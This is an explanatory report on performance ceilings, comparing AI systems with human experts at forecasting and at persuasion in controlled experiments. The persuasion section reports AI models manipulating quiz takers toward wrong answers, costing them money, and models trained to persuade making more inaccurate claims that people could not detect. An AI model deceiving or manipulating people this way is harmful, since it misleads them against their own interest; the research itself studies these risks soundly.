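The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. The lowest expected score on a set of questions is therefore the average of p(1 − p), which is close to zero for near-certain events and 0.25 for a coin toss.

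In the lamp game, the colour matched the digits in nine rounds out of ten. A player who always says 50 percent is calibrated and scores 0.25, while a player who can add up the digits scores 0.09.

Neither player can find the limit from their own uncertainty. Putting their stated probabilities into p(1 − p) gives 0.25 for the one who always says 50 percent and 0.09 for the better one. These match their actual scores, so both appear to have reached the limit. The same is true of every calibrated forecaster, however much information they are missing. Calibrated labels for photos had the same weakness.

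The top of the scale is no better a guide to the performance ceiling. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, converts Brier scores into an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), which is 50 for someone who always says 50 percent and 100 for someone who is always certain and always right. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) gives an index of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for an ordinary person. He rightly considers the superforecasters' figure much better than guesswork and much worse than omniscience, but the distance from omniscience doesn't measure how much forecasts could improve. An index of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097, and nobody could expect to do better than that if every question had a true probability of about 89 or 11 percent.

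### Markets that barely beat simple models

Daniel Reeves expects AI to become at most slightly superhuman at forecasting. He bases his case partly on Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), which compared prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, with simple statistical models. The markets' typical error was only about 3 percent smaller than the models' for American football games and 6 percent smaller for films' box-office takings. In squared error, which the Brier score uses, these gains are about 6 and 12 percent.

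The football model used only home advantage and the two teams' win-loss records. Bettors could also use injuries, tactics and anything else they knew, and they stood to lose money if they were wrong. If their forecasts were still only 3 percent better than the model's, there may be little room for further improvement.

In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander replies that the percentages make the gains look smaller than they are. Adding the teams' records to a model based only on which team was at home reduced the typical error by 0.8 points. Switching to the market reduced it by another 0.4, half the gain from knowing how good the teams were. The film model already included how many screens a film would open on and how often people had searched for it online, which is enough to tell an obscure independent film from a Disney blockbuster.

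He also argues that sport is a poor guide to world events because leagues design it to be unpredictable. Salary caps and draft systems keep teams evenly matched, since few people would watch a sport with predictable results. Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection and looked separately at games between a team with a winning record and a team with a losing one, which made up 37 percent of their data. In these games, the main betting market's error was 13.0 points and the simple model's was 13.5, so the market's advantage was still only about 4 percent. But these games also took place under the salary cap, and a football team with a losing record has a much better chance of winning than, say, a minor party in a national election.

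Alexander's best evidence that world events differ from sport comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that pays a group of proven forecasters, called Pros, to answer some of its questions. The Pros' Brier score was 0.13 points better than the score from guessing 50 percent on every question. In the sports data, the prediction markets' score was only 0.04 points better than the same baseline, so the football result can't be a general limit on forecasting accuracy.

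However, the larger number doesn't show that the Pros have room to improve. If half of all questions resembled "Will the United States bomb Canada next month?", with a true probability of 1 percent, and the other half were fair coin tosses, the best possible Brier score would be 0.13, which beats the constant guess by 0.12. Anyone who could recognize the very unlikely events would get this score. The Pros' 0.13 could come from a similar mixture, in which case they would have no headroom.

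Headroom probably varies between questions. Alexander suggests that someone who understood both AI and economics well enough might be able to predict almost perfectly whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. An average over hundreds of questions could show little headroom even if a few questions like this one had a lot.

### Three guesses at the ceiling

Alexander then tries to put numbers on the ceiling. He uses a scale based on Metaculus scores, on which an average person gets about 0, the Pros about 35 and a perfect forecaster about 100. The best team of human forecasters, which he takes to be a group called Samotsvety, gets 40 to 50. He makes three estimates, which he calls anchors, by assuming that the step from the best people to the best possible AI will be as large as some other step:

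- From a simple statistical model to a prediction market, as measured by Goel and colleagues. This gives a ceiling of 56.
- From ordinary professional forecasters to Samotsvety. This gives 65.
- From the best human chess players to optimal play, which he puts at three pawns, or three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He equates that gap with the one between the Pros and Samotsvety, and gets 85.

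He illustrates these scores with a hypothetical prediction market that gives a 50 percent chance to an event that later happens. On average, the best possible AI would have given that event a 54, 56 or 62 percent chance, depending on the anchor.

These seemingly tiny gains would require the AI to have a lot of information that market prices don't reflect. If the AI is calibrated and sorts such events into two groups of equal size, we can calculate how different the groups must be.

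| Anchor | Ceiling | Average forecast for events that happen | Groups the AI could tell apart | Brier score (market: 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model to market | 56 | 54% | 64% and 36% | 0.23 |
| Pros to Samotsvety | 65 | 56% | 67% and 33% | 0.22 |
| Chess | 85 | 62% | 74% and 26% | 0.19 |

Under the chess anchor, the AI could take a large set of events to which the market assigned a 50% chance and pick out a half in which three-quarters would happen. That ability would be very valuable to a government or a bank.

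The anchors are much less useful for finding the ceiling, because small changes in the assumptions change the estimate a lot. Samotsvety's score of 50 comes from its own account of its record, which Alexander describes as something of an advertisement. One of his reviewers thought 40 was more realistic under ordinary conditions. If the score is 50, Samotsvety is 15 points ahead of the Pros, and another step of that size gives an estimate of 65. If it is 40, the lead is only 5 points and the same method gives 45, which is lower than the score Samotsvety claims to have reached already.

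The chess anchor is even more sensitive. Three steps add 45 points to the human score if each step is 15 points, but only 15 if each is 5. If the gap in chess is five pawns, the upper end of the AI estimate that Alexander quotes, five 15-point steps would add 75 points, which puts the ceiling above a perfect score even if we start from the Pros' 35. There is also no reason to choose chess over Go, which would have given a lower ceiling because the best Go player's distance from the top engine is about the same as the range among professionals.

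Each of the three anchors measures one past advance by people or machines, and assumes that the next advance will be equally large and the last. Alexander says that people in 2010 would probably have thought a score of 35 was close to the maximum. The scale is also logarithmic, so equal steps don't represent equal improvements. He acknowledges these weaknesses, and warns that his rough arithmetic relied increasingly on AI. The anchors help readers imagine what a ceiling of 56 or 85 would be like, but they provide almost no evidence about which is correct.

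### Level with superforecasters from 2024

The other approach is to wait for a better forecaster, just as chess players waited for a better player. ForecastBench is the main test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. A new round of 500 questions about the future starts every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions" that a program generates from statistics, such as whether riots in the Philippines will be more frequent than usual. The other half are "market questions" from four forecasting platforms, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan will kill or injure at least 100 soldiers.

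In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters in accuracy. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model combine them. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41 percent of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15 percent. These results are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest difference in either direction.

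The comparison relies on a small, old set of superforecasters' predictions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous forum author, reports that 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions on a single day in July 2024. By August 2026, only 57 of their market questions had an outcome, although these count for half of their overall score. No AI system in the comparison answered the same questions. The institute adjusts every score for question difficulty to correct for this, but acknowledges that the correction becomes less reliable with time.

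Comparing the published index across dates can also be misleading. The superforecasters' index for market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts were two years old and hadn't changed. Dominus traced the fall to the index's scaling, which depends on the average difficulty of all the questions in the pool.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is a good one because superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their views, and earlier research found that teams beat individuals. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers trained people in general, but they single out teams. Good Judgment adds that answering some of the market questions,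 such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, is more like looking up statistics than judging a new political situation.

A reader of an earlier post by the Forecasting Research Institute made the opposite complaint, that a single AI model was competing against a crowd. Both complaints are fair. The human score comes from the median of many superforecasters' separate answers, which is usually more accurate than one superforecaster's answer but probably less accurate than what a team would produce by talking.

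### The market price as a competitor

People and models answering a market question on ForecastBench can see the probability implied by the market price ten days before the forecast is due. A system could therefore score well by repeating it. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5, the best model on the test in October 2025, had largely done so. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices and typically differed from them by half a percentage point.

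Dominus therefore tested whether any forecaster beat the market price. Of 527 entries with enough finished market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. Without the correction, two entries did significantly better: Cassi's system, by 0.022 Brier points (95 percent confidence interval 0.006 to 0.040), and the median superforecaster, by 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035).

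Dominus argues that it is fair to ignore the correction for the superforecasters and Cassi because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. The argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as the benchmark before anyone answered a question. It is less convincing for Cassi, which attracted attention by coming first on largely the same questions.

The test is also a little harder than it sounds because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was about 0.008 Brier points more accurate than the older price that entrants saw. A system that copied the price it saw would therefore count as worse than the market.

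If the superforecasters' lead is real, the platforms' prices in 2024 were below the ceiling, since people with access to those prices improved on them by 0.017 Brier points. This is modest evidence that forecasters can beat the crowd, but it isn't evidence that anyone can beat the superforecasters. Most of the platforms don't use real money, so their prices may be easier to beat than those of a large financial market.

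Market prices affect AI systems' scores so much that they complicate any claim about a common limit. The institute ran its own simple models on the same questions with and without the price. Their index was 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is barely better than always forecasting 50 percent. One anonymous system among the best 30 entries made two-thirds of its forecasts within half a percentage point of the market price. It might have copied the price or reached the same view independently. If many systems start from the same price and adjust it slightly, their scores will be close together regardless of where the ceiling is.

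A Financial Times test of American interest-rate decisions supports the same conclusion. According to Good Judgment, an AI forecaster did as well as the market but said it had relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment also reports that superforecasters beat the market, for example by giving a September 2025 rate cut a 100 percent chance when the market was in the low nineties. One such success is weak evidence, since saying 100 instead of 92 percent improves the Brier score by only 0.006 if the cut happens and worsens it by 0.15 if it doesn't.

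Some AI developers say they have beaten real-money markets by a wide margin. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a founder whose system turned $35 into $2 million on the betting site Kalshi in seven months. If this is true, some of Kalshi's prices were clearly wrong. But an AI can check hundreds of small markets a week for mistakes that a skilled person would also recognize, so the profits may reflect speed more than better judgment. The founder didn't expect to repeat this return because his system had already made most of the easy profits.

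### A parity date predicted in advance

In October 2025, superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5 had 0.101. The best models had been improving by about 0.016 a year. Bastani and colleagues extended this trend in a straight line and predicted that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 percent confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

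The institute announced probable parity in July 2026, four months before the central date.

| Questions | Predicted parity | 95% interval | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | November 2026 | December 2025 – January 2028 | Probable parity announced in July 2026 |
| Dataset | June 2026 | November 2025 – April 2027 | AI matched superforecasters in May 2026 |
| Market | March 2026 | March 2025 – December 2028 | An AI system first ranked higher on 29 June 2026 |

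People's predictions were further off. In a survey from early 2026, reported in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Beating the benchmark is slightly harder than drawing level, but that difference can hardly explain a gap of several years. Some superforecasters added that an early win for AI would reflect the benchmark's design more than forecasting skill.

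The extrapolation succeeded partly because the competitors changed. The extrapolation was based on language models with simple instructions and no access to news. The systems that reached parity were elaborate programs built around such models, which outside teams could submit only from October 2025. In November 2026, Alexander (2026) estimated in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that ordinary models were about six months behind the specialized ones and expected them to match top humans by the end of the year. The extrapolated November date was therefore probably slightly early for the kind of model on the original trend line, though the end of the year is well within the interval.

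As with speedrunning records, predicting the next milestone was much easier than finding the limit. The linear trend that reaches the superforecasters' score in November 2026 would reach a Brier score of zero, or perfect foresight, about five years later. The trend must flatten before then, but the data up to October 2025 did not indicate whether it would flatten at 0.08, 0.06 or 0.03.

### Bots against professionals

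Metaculus avoids the problem of ForecastBench's old human baseline by running a contest in which ten Pros and many AI forecasting programs, called bots, answer the same new questions each season. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions doesn't affect the choice. It then combines the forecasts on each side. The Pros have three days per question and can see and discuss each other's forecasts, which the bots can't see.

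If an event happens, the bots' score on that question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability).

Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The series below combines figures from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
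|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.5 to 6 |

The last interval follows from the published p-value of 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would show a difference at least this large 93.5 percent of the time.

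The bots have come much closer to the Pros since 2025. If the Pros gave an 80 percent chance to an event that happened, a bot scoring −20.03 would have given it about 65 percent, and a bot scoring −0.26 would have given it 79.8 percent. Better programs for searching and weighing evidence seem to have contributed. In the second quarter of 2025, a basic bot with a single prompt came second among all the bots, but by spring 2026 the best basic bot was 18th.

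The series also shows that a change over one season is weak evidence of a trend. After the fourth quarter of 2024, Metaculus reported that the top bots had improved relative to the Pros, though not significantly. The Pros' lead then more than doubled over the next two seasons. The change from spring to summer 2026 is also well within the range of chance (p = 0.784).

Individual Pros still have an edge. In spring 2026, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best bots. So averaging more forecasts improves accuracy only if the additional forecasters are good enough, and a poor result from a large crowd of bots isn't evidence of where the ceiling is.

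Bots also compete with the public in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with about 50 questions. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. On 20 August, while the summer Cup was still running, a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). Metaculus users had earlier given a bot a 15 percent chance of winning the summer Cup.

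Rankings in the Cup depend heavily on luck and on how many questions a forecaster answers. Only two of the top ten forecasters in spring were also in the top ten partway through the summer tournament. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd out of 1,130 in spring, in the top 3 percent. But it also ranked 33rd among the 54 forecasters who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, below that group's median.

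### Why parity doesn't settle the question

When an AI first matches human forecasters, its score doesn't show whether it will stop improving there or go far beyond them. In July 2026, Scott Alexander estimated on Astral Codex Ten that the best AI systems scored about 31 on the Metaculus scale and the top professionals 36, with AI gaining 0.9 points a month. On that trend, AI would be about six points ahead by July 2027, but if it plateaued at the human level, the two would be roughly even. Alexander expected to have a good idea of which was happening within a year and a decisive answer within two.

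Even then, a small lead would be hard to detect. Under Alexander's lowest anchor, the best possible AI would beat a market at 50 percent by about 4 points per question on Metaculus's head-to-head score. The lead would be smaller on questions with nearly certain answers, so the average might be 2 points or less. With 99 shared questions, the spring contest had a margin of error of 3.6 points. Reducing this to 2 points would take about 320 questions, or more than three seasons. Until then, results would be very similar whether the ceiling was at the human level or at Alexander's 56.

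The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and Harford wrote in October that the institute was collecting more human forecasts. If all forecasters answered the same questions at the same time, there would be no need to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment expects the new round to become outdated like the old one unless superforecasters can work in teams and update their forecasts.

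Live contests have a different problem, because the human side changes too. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, points out that top forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis. If a better AI improves the Pros' forecasts as much as the bots', the gap stays near zero while both get more accurate, and anyone looking only at the gap would see a plateau. A contest could detect this by including some forecasters who don't use AI, or by comparing both teams with a fixed simple model.

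Even a real plateau at the human level might not be the ceiling. AI forecasters might instead be relying on market prices set by people, or missing evidence for mundane reasons. De Neufville notes that they still fail to open some web pages that people can read. He takes such easily fixed faults as a sign that AI is not close to its ceiling, but expects others, such as overconfidence, to be harder to fix. Opening more pages might improve forecasts very little, though, if the missing ones rarely contain anything important.

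A clear lead for AI systems would be easier to interpret. If they beat teams of Pros by a wide margin over several seasons, using the same public sources, there was at least that much headroom above the Pros' performance. The reason for the lead would matter less. De Neufville describes Preseen's system reading official election results in Amharic for one Cup question and Vatican newsletters for another. People could also have read these, but they rarely have time.

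Forecasts about AI may already show room for improvement. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. A single surprise proves little, since events given a 5 percent chance should happen one time in 20. But if forecasters consistently underestimate progress, they could reduce their errors by expecting it to be faster. Some experts dispute that the error is consistent.

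Parity also applies only to ordinary questions about whether something will happen. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a party's victory would change the chance of a stock-market crash. The experts Alexander spoke to believed AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions. If even the best human answers are poor, there could be a lot of room for improvement. However, conditional questions are hard to score because the condition often never comes true.

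The institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build competing civilizations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to see how often each outcome follows. The same replays could provide the true probability p for each question, which records of real elections and wars don't contain. Researchers could then calculate the average of p(1 − p), the lowest expected squared error, and see how close the best human and AI forecasters come to it. They would have to group all the saved games that look the same to the forecaster, because a forecaster who can't see a rival's hidden army has a higher minimum error than one who can. The result would apply to the game, and world events might be more or less predictable.

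## Persuasion

The best AI systems have only recently matched superforecasters at forecasting. Persuasion is the other task on which Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to be near the limit, but AI already clearly outperforms the best human persuaders researchers have tested, at least in typed conversations. We can therefore check what ceiling we would have estimated from the human persuaders' results alone.

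### How researchers measure persuasion

A persuasive effect is the shift in average agreement caused by a conversation, in percentage points relative to a control group. Researchers ask people how much they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, randomly assign them to talk with a persuader or to have a conversation about something unrelated (the control group), and then ask again. If average agreement rises from 40 to 53 among people who met a persuader, and from 40 to 41 in the control group, the persuasive effect is 12 points. This could mean that everybody moved by 12 points, or that one person in five moved by 60 and the rest didn't move.

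The most obvious cap on persuasion is the end of the rating scale. On a 100-point scale, someone who already rates a policy at 90 can move up by only 10 points. If half the participants start at 90 and half at 30, no persuader can achieve an average upward shift of more than 40 points.

Real effects are usually much smaller than that, so other factors must limit them. One is prior commitment, since many people have held their view for years and already know the arguments against it. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) measured how far short messages shifted opinion on ten American political issues. The messages shifted opinion much more on veterans' healthcare than on affirmative action, where more people had probably made up their minds.

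Attention also limits persuasion, because an argument can only work if the listener reads or hears it, and a ten-minute conversation has room for only a few arguments. The performance ceiling for persuasion therefore depends on the listeners, the issue, and the time available.

### The case for a low ceiling

One argument for a low ceiling comes from evolution. Talking others into sharing food or joining an alliance has helped people leave descendants for as long as language has existed, whereas hardly anybody did so by being good at calculus. Natural selection may therefore have brought human persuasion much closer to its limit than human mathematics. AI Futures Project's point that life on the savanna never rewarded accurate forecasts doesn't apply to persuasion, which was useful there.

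Evolution could only improve persuasion by people, who have human memory and speak at human speed, so an argument from evolution is about the human endpoint. Evolution also shaped listeners to resist persuasion, because being too easily persuaded harms them. This resistance limits every kind of persuader, but it may work less well against methods that no human has been able to use.

The best experimental evidence for a low ceiling came from a 2024 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. They had 24 language models of very different sizes write 720 political messages of roughly 150 to 250 words, and tested the messages on 25,982 Americans. A model with 38 billion parameters shifted opinion by 5.8 points on average. Each tenfold increase in size added about 2.9 points, so each further point required a much larger model. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those written by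 the human researchers.

A curve like this rises more and more slowly but never levels off, so it doesn't imply a ceiling by itself. The researchers based their case for a ceiling on why the larger models did better. They scored each message on whether it was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. Once they accounted for these scores, model size no longer made a significant difference. The largest models already had perfect scores, so they expected an "imminent ceiling" on what larger models could add, at about 12 points.

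This reasoning has a gap because a score that every good message gets can't distinguish good messages from excellent ones, so it can't show that excellent ones are impossible. The researchers also pointed out that nobody had trained these models to persuade, and that their estimate applied only to single messages.

A year later, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested conversations instead, with 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 participants. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Both had larger effects than model size, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The earlier curve had flattened because the study varied only model size, much as a language model's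 loss levels off if its developers add data without making the model bigger.

Contests between people and AI also seemed to support a low ceiling at first, because they often ended close to a draw. *This House Debates AI* describes 100 debates between Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters. Judges gave the model 51.2 percent of the wins, and it ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap when GPT-4 had personal data about its opponent. GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4 percent of the cases where the two sides were not equally persuasive. But a pooled analysis of seven early studies, which Linch (2026) cites in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, found no significant difference between people and language models.

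### AI against expert persuaders

The strongest test so far is Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals in a text chat, typically for 14 minutes. They didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to rely on information.

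The researchers tried hard to find and motivate good human persuaders. They recruited five groups:

- Random laypeople came from an online survey platform and could earn a £10 bonus for finishing in the top tenth.
- Selected laypeople were the top performers among 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament.
- Elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them.
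- Coached elite debaters were 43 of the same debaters, who returned after eight hours with a coaching tool.
- Professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour.

Every group except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The selected laypeople and the debaters also got a bonus for each conversation, based on how well they did compared with AI.

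| Persuaders | Number of people | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI was more persuasive than every group and was ahead on all ten issues. The 95 percent confidence interval for its lead over the elite debaters was 3.1 to 6.1 points, and a second analysis combining the first two experiments estimated that lead at 6.0 points. AI's own effect was about 13 or 14 points, slightly above the ceiling of 12 proposed in 2024, although that ceiling was for single messages to Americans.

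The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them and see the instructions it had been given. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. After using the tool, they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance (95 percent confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5).

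Eight hours is not much training, though. Shin Jinseo learned from Go engines for years before he beat one with a two-stone handicap. The debaters had also never been able to practise with reliable feedback, because persuaders rarely learn how much a listener's opinion changed, whereas Go players know who won each game. With years of reliable feedback, people might do considerably better than 9.7 points.

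AI led the human persuaders by 8.7 points among people who initially disagreed more than most (the 25th percentile), but by only 3.7 points among those who already agreed more than most (the 75th percentile). We would expect this difference if the end of the scale limits the effect, although people who agree may also have heard the best arguments before. AI's lead was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue.

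The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also persuade people to donate money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Their partner was either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Relative to the control group, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

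That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence. Linch objects that success with fractions of a pound may not carry over to ordinary donations. That objection is reasonable because people may give away a small windfall far more readily than their own savings.

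### What the human results would have predicted

Suppose the researchers had tested only people. Could they have estimated how persuasive a machine might be?

Hackenburg and colleagues modelled the true ability of the persuaders in each group as a normal distribution. The estimated spread for the elite debaters was zero, because their results differed no more than they would by chance. The researchers replaced this implausible figure with the spread across all groups, a standard deviation of 0.7 points. They estimated AI's effect at 13.9 points, averaged over the first two experiments, which is 5.6 points, or eight standard deviations, above the debaters' average of 8.3.

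Under this model, the best of a million elite debaters would have an effect of about 11.7 points. If all eight billion people on Earth were elite debaters, the best would reach about 12.8. A normal distribution has no endpoint, so no score is strictly impossible under the model. But anyone using it to estimate a practical limit, as statisticians do with sprint times, would have chosen one below what AI had already achieved.

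But the answer depends heavily on the spread. The researchers calculated that a new persuader from any of the groups would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of exceeding AI. The chance was highest for the selected laypeople, at 0.09 percent. Given their average of 7.2 points, this implies a standard deviation of about 2 points, three times the debaters'. Among a million people like them, about 900 would be more persuasive than AI, and the best would reach about 17 points. The debaters' results would therefore have suggested a limit that was too low. An effect as large as AI's would have been within the range implied by the selected laypeople's results, but those results would have given no reason to expect it from a machine.

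Luck makes the spread hard to measure. A stopwatch records a sprinter's time almost perfectly, but each debater had only about 18 conversations, with listeners who differed greatly. If the result of a single conversation typically varies by 20 points, an average over 18 conversations varies by almost 5 points by chance. The best average among 56 equally good debaters would then be about 19 points, well above AI's, so record performances in persuasion would mostly reflect luck.

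The researchers therefore pulled each person's estimate towards the average for their group. After this correction, none of the 318 individual estimates exceeded AI's. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, which is only 0.2 points above the average for coached debaters. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that no exceptional person was among them, because with so few conversations per person, the correction would pull even a very good persuader's estimate close to the group's average.

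The check is more informative without the correction. Three of the 318 estimates were then significantly above AI's, but about 16 would be expected if all the persuaders were exactly as good as AI. This is good evidence that expert persuaders as a group are worse than AI, but it doesn't rule out a rare individual who is as good.

### Speed, length and the number of claims

Human results were a poor guide to AI's performance partly because all the people in the experiment shared the same limits. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words in less than a second. The debaters differed in skill, but human writing speed, the most important constraint, limited them all, just as having only two seconds to look at the digits limited the players in the lamp game.

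In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by making the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and adjusting its instructions daily until its average message was about as long as a debater's. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Participants also rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it. Their sense of being understood fell only about half as much, and they found the AI more human.

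The experiment changed speed and length together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. The chat program also slowed people down because they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for an answer. Many professionals can do both outside the laboratory.

The researchers think that speed and length make AI more persuasive because they let it make more factual claims. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slower version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasive effect. Accurate claims were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders made things up.

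The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54 percent, which implies an increase from about 3 to fewer than 5 per conversation. The slower AI made more than twice as many but only tied with them, so the debaters apparently persuaded more with each claim. An AI that matched their persuasiveness per claim and kept its speed might be more persuasive than any system in the experiment.

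Reading time limits how much more persuasive AI can become by writing more. Six replies of 294 words total about 1,760 words, which take more than seven minutes to read at a typical 240 words a minute, or about half of a 14-minute conversation. Twice as much text would leave the participant no time to answer. Under these rules, further large gains would have to come from choosing better arguments or from training models to persuade, which helped considerably in 2025.

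### Five to ten months later

The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered the same policy questions. Most of the effect had disappeared by then.

| | Right after the conversation | After 5 to 10 months | 95% interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

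AI was still ahead, but by 1.5 points instead of 5.6. The headroom above human persuaders therefore depends on when researchers measure the effect. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it the participants gave.

The remaining 1.9 points make it less likely that participants moved their ratings only to please the researchers, since few people would remember to do so many months later. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

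### Persuasion against people's own interest

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about persuading people to act against their own self-interest, and none of the four experiments tested this directly. Changing your mind about a policy usually requires no sacrifice. Donating costs money, but people who give to a children's charity may be glad they did.

The closest test is Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Participants answered ten two-choice quiz questions and earned money for correct answers. Some chatted with either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who tried to persuade them to choose the correct answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders earned money each time they succeeded.

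| Persuader's aim | Claude succeeded | People succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |

Participants who took the quiz alone got 70.2 percent right. This fell to 55.1 percent when Claude argued for the wrong answer and to 62.4 percent when a person did. Claude therefore lowered accuracy by about twice as much, which also reduced participants' earnings. The gap between Claude and human persuaders was smaller when they argued for the correct answer, perhaps partly because participants already got most questions right on their own, which left less room for improvement.

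These participants acted against their interest because they believed something false. Persuading someone to knowingly accept a loss is a different and possibly much harder task. The result also depended on the model. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, the overall success rate was not significantly higher than that of people in the first study.

Claude's advantage over the human persuaders also shrank as participants gained practice, starting at about 13 points on the first question and falling by about one point with each further question. If participants had stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice less often afterwards. They didn't become warier of human persuaders in the same way. Loss of trust may therefore limit a deceptive AI system more in a long relationship than in a single conversation.

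The two studies differ on why AI wins. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words of complete certainty, such as "totally", and that this accounted for part of its advantage. In the newer experiments, AI used fewer such words than people did and still won. AI wrote more than people did in both studies, and in the quiz Claude wrote about five times as much as the human persuaders.

### Outside the experiments

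All these experiments used text and paid strangers who had agreed to take part. A voice, a visible face or an existing friendship might help a human persuader more than it would help a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the experts they tested.

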